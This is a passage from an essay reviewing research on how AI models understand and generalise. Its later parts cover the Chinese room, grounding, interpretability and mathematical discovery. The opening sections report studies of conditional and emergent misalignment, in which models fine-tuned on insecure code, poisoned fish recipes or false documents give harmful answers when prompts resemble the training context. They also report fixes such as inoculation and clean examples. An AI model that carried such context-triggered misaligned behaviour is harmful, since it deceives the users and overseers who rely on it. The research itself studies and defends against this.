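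That prompt is a request for malice, so some of this is the model following instructions. More surprisingly, prompts with no such request can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from harmless prompts that resembled the training prompt only in form, including some that meant the opposite. The effect was usually weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

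Dubiński and colleagues also reexamined a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. An earlier study had found no emergent misalignment after training on it, but they found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained similar statements about education. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related failure with an invented word that marked a quarantined setting. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, prompts that mentioned "quarantine mode" raised the rate of misaligned answers even without the invented word. Such prompts had no such effect before the fine-tuning.

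Context can control a trait without any label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Kwon and colleagues asked why some prompts bring a trait back and others don't. For each test prompt, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the training examples. They also measured how similar the wording of the test prompt was to that of the training prompt. The table shows how well each kind of similarity predicted the return of misalignment and, in a harmless version of the experiment, of capital letters. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranked the prompts perfectly.

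| Similarity to training | Misalignment, 7B | Misalignment, 14B | Capitals, 7B | Capitals, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Text of the prompt | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.24 | −0.19 |

The internal state was a much better predictor, but it may not explain why the trait returns. For capitals, the best predictions came from layers near the output, where the state may already reflect a choice to begin with a capital letter. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Copying the internal state from one prompt to another would test whether it causes the trait to return.

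Better training examples can teach a model which part of a prompt matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) used training sets in which 5 percent of the examples showed a wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers paired these clean examples with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, including some that rejected it, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the usual request for the unwanted trait. In all six setups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, including kinds of prompt not used in training. Repeating the clean examples just as often but putting the request before all of them worked less well, so the model benefited from seeing what should happen when the request was absent or negated.

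### Why some labels change what a model learns

The returning traits are consistent with a model tying what it learns to the label, so that the content disappears when the label does. The disclaimers are strong evidence against this as a general explanation, because they appeared at the top of every false document and the belief survived without them. A cue can also affect when a model mentions something without removing the belief. Slocum and colleagues' standard method put a short, meaningless tag before each document. The tag made the trained model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still asserted the claim when asked.

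How surprising the training text is, given its label, explains more of the results. "You always speak in Spanish" makes a Spanish answer very likely, while "this document is false" does little to make "450°F" likely. The instruction to pretend includes the false story and tells the model to answer accordingly, so the training chats contain less new information. The disclaimer with a summary is harder to explain, because it also described the story and should have made the documents easier to predict. The summary may leave out too many details, which the model then learns from the 40,000 documents. Researchers could check this by measuring how well the model predicts the same documents under each label.

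Slocum and colleagues' role-playing account fits the summary better, since a disclaimer describes a text without asking the model to play a part. It would also explain why pretending worked best in chats, where the model speaks as an assistant that can adopt a role. But it fits a request to speak Spanish less well, and an adapter assigns no role. The two accounts may overlap, because giving a model a role is one way to make its next words predictable.

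The difference might instead be between facts and habits. GPT-4.1 could already speak Spanish on request, while Llama had to learn a detailed false story. The cipher failure supports this, since a request couldn't give the model an ability it lacked. But the instruction to pretend blocked false facts, so labels can work on facts when the prompt supplies the content and asks the model to use it.

No experiment has compared all these labels on the same material. Researchers could train models on the same chats about 450°F ovens, with the same story in every system prompt, and vary only the sentence after the story: "This is false", "Pretend this is true" or "Always give 450°F as the answer". If the request to answer 450°F kept the model from believing the 450°F claim as effectively as the pretend label did, the model would not need to understand the story as pretense for the label to work.

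## What understanding requires, and how the main accounts read the evidence

Two people can agree on every result about Anna's cup and still disagree about whether the model understands the story, because they mean different things by "understands". Some require contact with the world outside the text, while others require that a model use a concept correctly in new situations or have the right internal organization. Some researchers think it is a mistake to contrast understanding with pattern matching, and others hold that any claim about a model's internal states must start from its behavior. The experiments are much more relevant to some of these views than to others.

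### Text without the world

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rules give, and passes it back. The people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything the program requires and still understands no Chinese.

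Test scores can't refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because he grants from the start that the room passes every test. On his view, a more capable language model would only be a better rule book. The usual objection is that the man in the room is one part of a larger system, and the system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese though no single brain cell does. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics answer that the man's lack of understanding doesn't show whether the program running in his head understands. Searle and his critics disagree about what follows from the story, so an experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute.

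Part of the argument's appeal comes from imagining the man's experience of looking at characters that mean nothing to him. But whether a system has experiences is a separate question from whether it can track what Anna believes. Millière and Buckner discuss consciousness separately from meaning and reasoning, and point out that even a system with some agency need not be conscious. They also describe the philosopher Emma Borg's view that a model's sentences can have meaning because the model defers to a community of speakers, although it lacks what conscious understanding requires. Someone who reserves the word "understanding" for conscious understanding can therefore accept every result on nested contexts and still deny that models understand.

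The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation M between the set E of expressions and the set I of things that speakers intend to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines understanding an expression as working out the intent behind it. In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. The octopus manages small talk, and when she describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can get by with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't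 help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

Unlike Searle's room, the octopus fails a test that a language model can also take. When Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, its replies were useless, but any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot has been trained on many descriptions of bear attacks. Good advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller's stronger claim that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning at all because nothing in its training connects words to things.

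Durt gives the fullest defense of this stronger claim in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. Linguists call the text around a word its "co-text". Context also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and what people know from living in the world. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. In Durt's view, a language model has only co-text, however large its context window.

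Durt's main opponent is the computer scientist Christopher Manning. In Manning's example, someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, and so knows part of what the word means. Manning thinks language models learn meanings in the same way. Durt replies that the definition helps only because the reader already understands "Indian" and "oboe". A person who knew how every word in a language relates to every other word, but not what any of them meant, would learn nothing from the definition. Babies, by contrast, understand a good deal about people and situations before they learn their first word.

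Durt argues that people wrote the training texts in real situations, so the patterns in those texts reflect the situations, and a model can use them to make up for much of the context it lacks. Durt therefore doesn't conclude that models just parrot text. On this account, a high score on false-belief stories would measure how well text can substitute for experience of other people.

It is hard to say what result would count against this view. Giving a model a body would not, because Durt argues that signals from sensors and motors would only be more co-text. But a brain also receives only signals from the eyes, ears and other organs. If those signals put a person in contact with the world, Durt needs to explain why a camera's signals could not do the same for a model. Durt's answer is that the world already means something to people before they use language, but the dispute is about whether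 a machine could ever be in that position.

Some philosophers question whether words need this kind of contact. On Saul Kripke's theory, speakers pass a name along from one to another, and it keeps referring to whatever it was first given to. Someone can therefore use "shehnai" to refer to the instrument while knowing almost nothing about it. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this theory to language models, if models count as members of a community of speakers. Critics object that speakers must intend to use a word as others do, and that models may have no intentions. Even if the theory does apply to models, it shows only that their words can refer to shehnais, which doesn't require understanding what a shehnai is.

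Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that people understand terms like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although there is nothing to point to. They argue that such terms get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. The argument works better for abstract words than for "purple" or "oboe".

### Using a concept where it is new

In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the core of understanding as being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation", a requirement that can be tested.

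Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models with puzzles about strings of letters. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". They then swapped b and u in the alphabet, so that b came after t. Under the same rule, "q r s t" should now become "q r s b", while a solver using the ordinary alphabet would answer "q r s u". People did well with both alphabets, and the models did worse with the altered one. The method is the same as Ullman's with the transparent bag. The models were from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

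Mancoridis and colleagues add that someone who understands a concept should apply it coherently across different tasks. The models they tested could define a haiku or a rhyme scheme far more reliably than they could use it. This account fits how teachers judge students. Understanding in this sense matters in practice because people who rely on a model's answer need it to stay correct when the question changes slightly. On this account, o3-mini isn't applying the concept of belief coherently when it becomes nearly perfect on false beliefs but gets most true ones wrong.

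People often fall short of the same standard, which is a problem for the account. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, but many of them took numbers like 798 to be odd. Adults also agreed that any three-sided shape is a triangle, but when asked to pick triangles, they left out scalene ones, whose sides all differ in length. Some insisted that these weren't really triangles.

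These people stated a definition correctly and then misapplied it. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the same mistake in a model as a sign that it lacks the concept. If understanding required perfect coherence, many adults would not understand what an even number is. Coherence more plausibly comes in degrees, in which case a model's error rate matters only in comparison with people's error rate on the same tasks.

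Of these accounts, Mitchell's is the most open to revision by new results. A model that kept answering correctly as testers varied the tasks would meet its requirement, even if it had learned everything from text.

### Three tiers of internal organization

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It could pass any conversational test of that length by looking up the answers, but few people would say it understands. If it doesn't, then to judge whether a system understands, we have to know how it produces its answers as well as whether they are correct.

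Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and look for these connections inside models.

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | A record of an Othello board |
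| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A method for addition on a circle |

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to something in the input. Researchers found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or included a picture of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what physical form it had, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes.

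The evidence for the middle tier comes from a small model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it still made legal moves, even in the quarter of all possible games that begin with an opening its trainers had left out of the training data. Simple probes could identify the state of all 64 squares, but only when they classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. When researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it made moves that were legal only on the changed board. The slot and router that Steele and colleagues found would also belong to this tier, since they let a model keep the cup's real color separate from the color Anna thinks it is.

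### How a network learned to add on a circle

The example of principled understanding is a tiny network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

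Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score made up of several terms of this form, each with a different value of k:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term is largest, with a value of 1, when c is the correct answer. But one term isn't enough to pick out that answer, as two values of k chosen for illustration show:

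| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 62 | −0.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With k = 1, the neighboring answer 14 scores almost exactly as high as 13. With k = 30, 14 scores much lower, but 62 scores nearly as high as 13. Only 13 scores high for both values of k. The real network used five values of k.

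The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that the network had developed this method gradually, alongside its memorized answers. Training also penalized large weights, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply once this penalty had removed the memorized answers. The network got the training sums right both before and after the change, so a test that used only those sums would have missed the difference.

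### Many mechanisms at once

A large model runs many mechanisms of very different quality at the same time, so Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models understand whatever they answer correctly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations that the answer ends in 95 and that it ends in 5. In tests with syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that followed the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model responded to whether the premises were plausible and could override it.

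This would explain much of the mixed evidence on nested contexts. On CenterBench, models handled implausible sentences well when the nesting was shallow, but relied more on familiar pairings as it got deeper. We would expect this if a mechanism for processing sentence structure competed with knowledge of what waiters and mailmen usually do.

Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because people can override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They would therefore trust a model less than a person with the same scores. People do have this ability, but the adults who called 798 odd didn't use it, and Beckmann and Queloz give no figures for how often people override their shortcuts.

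The mixture also makes the account hard to refute, because we can always credit a model's successes to good mechanisms and blame its failures on bad ones. To test the account fairly, we would identify a mechanism first, use it to predict which new items the model should get right, and then check. The account would lose support if models with the mechanism did no better on those items than models without it. Millière and Buckner cite work that already complicates the Othello example, suggesting that the model relies on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than on one consistent method for tracking the board.

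The addition network reaches the highest of the three tiers, yet it can't count objects or explain what a sum is for. Most people would hesitate to say that it understands addition. The tiers seem to measure how well a system has organized one task, but "understanding" ordinarily also implies being able to use what one knows elsewhere.

Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by separating crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem. Fluid understanding is close to what Mitchell asks for. Beckmann and Queloz cite ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require inferring an unstated rule, as evidence that models find it difficult. This evidence is weaker now that newer models have scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2, one version of the test.

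### Translating nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Their evidence comes from texts in which they replaced most or all of the content words with random, pronounceable strings but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed". One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which could mean almost anything on its own. When the sentence appeared in a longer passage altered in the same way, the model reconstructed it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

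A model might have memorized a published text, so they also used a sports story on the day that ESPN posted it. These are some of the phrases and what Gemini 2.5 Pro made of them:

| Original | Nonsense version | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 88 receptions for 884 yards | 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| the Dolphins | the Phlal | the Eagles |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |
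| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |

The numbers gave the model a strong clue that the story was about American football. In another case, OpenAI's o3 turned a question about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into one about the food additive MSG in the United States. When the researchers put back the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked beef is safe to eat straight from the package.

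They also tried 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcasts, films and television. They compared each translation with its original by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They call this a rough measure and left the full results for a later paper.

A harder version replaced every content word in a legal passage with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still identified the topic as federal law overriding state law. It also named Massachusetts, as the original did, but wrote about cigarette packages instead of hearing aids. The passage comes from a published paper, so the model may have partly memorized it. It may also have drawn on a real court case about cigarette advertising in Massachusetts. The sports story is better evidence because the model could not have encountered it in training.

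These translations can't come from matching familiar content words, since few or none are left. The models must have used grammar and the way sentences fit together. If pattern matching means answering from surface regularities and not from structure, the experiment is evidence that the models do more than match patterns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use the phrase more broadly, for any process that fits an input to learned patterns, however abstract. In their sense, people match patterns too, for example when they read a blurred word from the words around it. Some of the disagreement with skeptics is about what "pattern matching" means.

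The experiment also suggests that models may sometimes rely on what texts usually say instead of following the argument. The sportswriter warned readers not to let one great season make them forget the years before it. A reader who followed that argument could tell that the earlier years must have been worse, even without knowing the words. Gemini instead wrote of "steady growth", which fits a sports story but not the warning. Researchers could test this further with passages that describe something unlikely, such as a mailman seating a waiter. If models reconstructed a more usual event instead, much of their success would come from knowing what texts typically contain.

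This account would also be empty if every kind of thinking counted as pattern matching. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas avoid this by contrasting pattern matching with the workings of a calculator, which applies the same steps to any numbers. They think people do rigorous mathematics by extending their pattern matching with tools such as written notation and diagrams. Evidence that people or models often follow rules regardless of content, without such tools, would therefore count against their account. The addition network is a small example of a system that learned such a rule.

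### Levels of explanation

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly analyzes the same dispute using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The sum 36 + 59 shows how the levels differ.

| Level | Question | Answer for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the sum |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Carrying digits, or combining an estimate with the final digits |
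| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Brain cells or computer chips |

Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes what a model's training rewards, which belongs to the computational level, and explains almost nothing about the algorithm. Similarly, "gravity acting on water" is a true description of a river, but it doesn't explain the river's particular course.

Kelly's argument is a good objection to the slogan that language models are "just" pattern matchers. It shows that the charge must specify an algorithm, such as "return the color after the word 'believes'." The more careful version of the charge already does this, so the objection doesn't affect it. Researchers can find out whether a model follows such an algorithm.

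Kelly also criticizes the alternatives, arguing that a list of circuits explains particular behaviors but not how they combine into a whole system, and that comparisons with the human mind don't identify the mechanism. Kelly proposes instead that models compress the structure of human knowledge as language records it. The compression keeps the form of a well-supported claim but loses its connection to the evidence. For example, a model can produce a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist.

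Kelly supports the proposal with cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby's principle that a system can cope with a varied environment only if it has enough internal variety. Kelly infers that a model trained on human language has to develop rich internal representations. But Block's table of stored conversations would also have enormous variety, so the principle can't establish that a model represents anything in an organized way. Evidence for that has to come from studies of actual models. If those studies kept finding only separate stored associations, Kelly's middle level would have little to explain.

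### Why internal evidence needs behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who look inside a model can't decide what they have found without studying what the model does in many different situations.

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it. A defense lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next, while acceptance depends on practical needs. A probe that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false could be detecting either belief or acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the evidence or the stakes and see whether the model still relied on the claim.

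The experiments on false facts support this. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe gave much the same result for claims in a prompt and claims from training, but the model's behavior under challenge showed that it held the prompt claims much less firmly. Their stricter probe detected differences that the standard one missed, so better internal tools may close some of the gap between probes and behavioral tests.

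Friedman and Duede take their model from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody could discover flight by studying a single feather. Researchers have to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute.

The behavior has to come from what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question:

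P(pass | ability absent) ≈ 0

A set of stories in which every character is mistaken isn't a severe test of whether a model understands belief, because it could pass by always assuming a mistake. Adding stories about true beliefs makes the test much more severe.

Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one setting may not hold in another. They see the resulting slow progress as a reason for caution, not as a flaw in their approach. Zhang's role-play tests show how serious this limit on generalizing is, since changing the layout of a scene was enough to make one model reveal speech that its character couldn't hear.

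Behavioral evidence is also limited, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Questioning models could not have shown that they store believed and real colors in the same slot. Friedman and Duede don't reject such findings, but they want behavior to come first. Their view would be weaker if internal measurements regularly predicted behavior in new situations better than earlier behavior did. Kwon and colleagues found some evidence in this direction, in that a model's internal state was a better predictor than the prompts' wording of which prompts would bring back a trait. They did not compare it with predictions from the model's past behavior.

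### What research mathematics changes

Millière and Buckner report that models are getting better at competition problems that require step-by-step proofs, and in 2026 models also produced new results in research mathematics. The invariant subspace problem illustrates what research problems demand. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Proving that the answer is no takes a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace. The accounts differ on what it would show about a model if the model found one.

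Searle's argument is unaffected, since the man in the room could copy out a proof as easily as an answer to a question. The claim that words need contact with things is harder to defend here, because nobody has seen or held an infinite-dimensional operator. Mathematicians learn about such objects mostly through definitions, proofs and worked examples, and a model can get all of these from text. Piantadosi and Hill's view that relations to other concepts can supply meaning is most convincing here. Durt could reply that mathematicians build on earlier experience of counting and measuring, which a model lacks, but a model can apparently produce new mathematics without that experience.

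Solving an open problem is strong evidence that a model meets Mitchell's requirement of doing the right thing in a new situation, because there was no earlier solution to memorize. A valid proof also has to use terms such as "closed" and "bounded" in the same sense throughout. But a published proof is a selected success, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether the same model would apply the concepts correctly in a slightly different problem. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

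For Beckmann and Queloz, such a result suggests fluid understanding, because training could not have supplied the finished argument. They would still want to know whether the model found the short proof by grasping the underlying principle or by using many rough heuristics to produce candidates until one worked. The proof reads the same either way, so researchers could tell only by studying the model's internal activity.

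The careful version of the pattern-matching charge, that models succeed only on cases close to their training examples, becomes harder to defend. One could reply that mathematicians have already built counterexamples for more general kinds of spaces, and that a model could adapt their methods. But human mathematicians also build on earlier methods, and if "close to the training examples" includes an open problem that specialists have worked on for decades, the charge places little limit on what models can do. Such results fit easily with the view of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, who already hold that people do mathematics by pattern matching with good notation.

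Mathematical discovery also meets Friedman and Duede's standard for a severe test unusually well. A counterexample to a long-standing conjecture can be easy to check but almost impossible to find by trying possibilities at random, so a system without mathematical ability would almost certainly not produce one. By the same standard, the test covers only mathematics. Researchers would have to test separately whether a model that can find such a counterexample also keeps track of what Mira heard.
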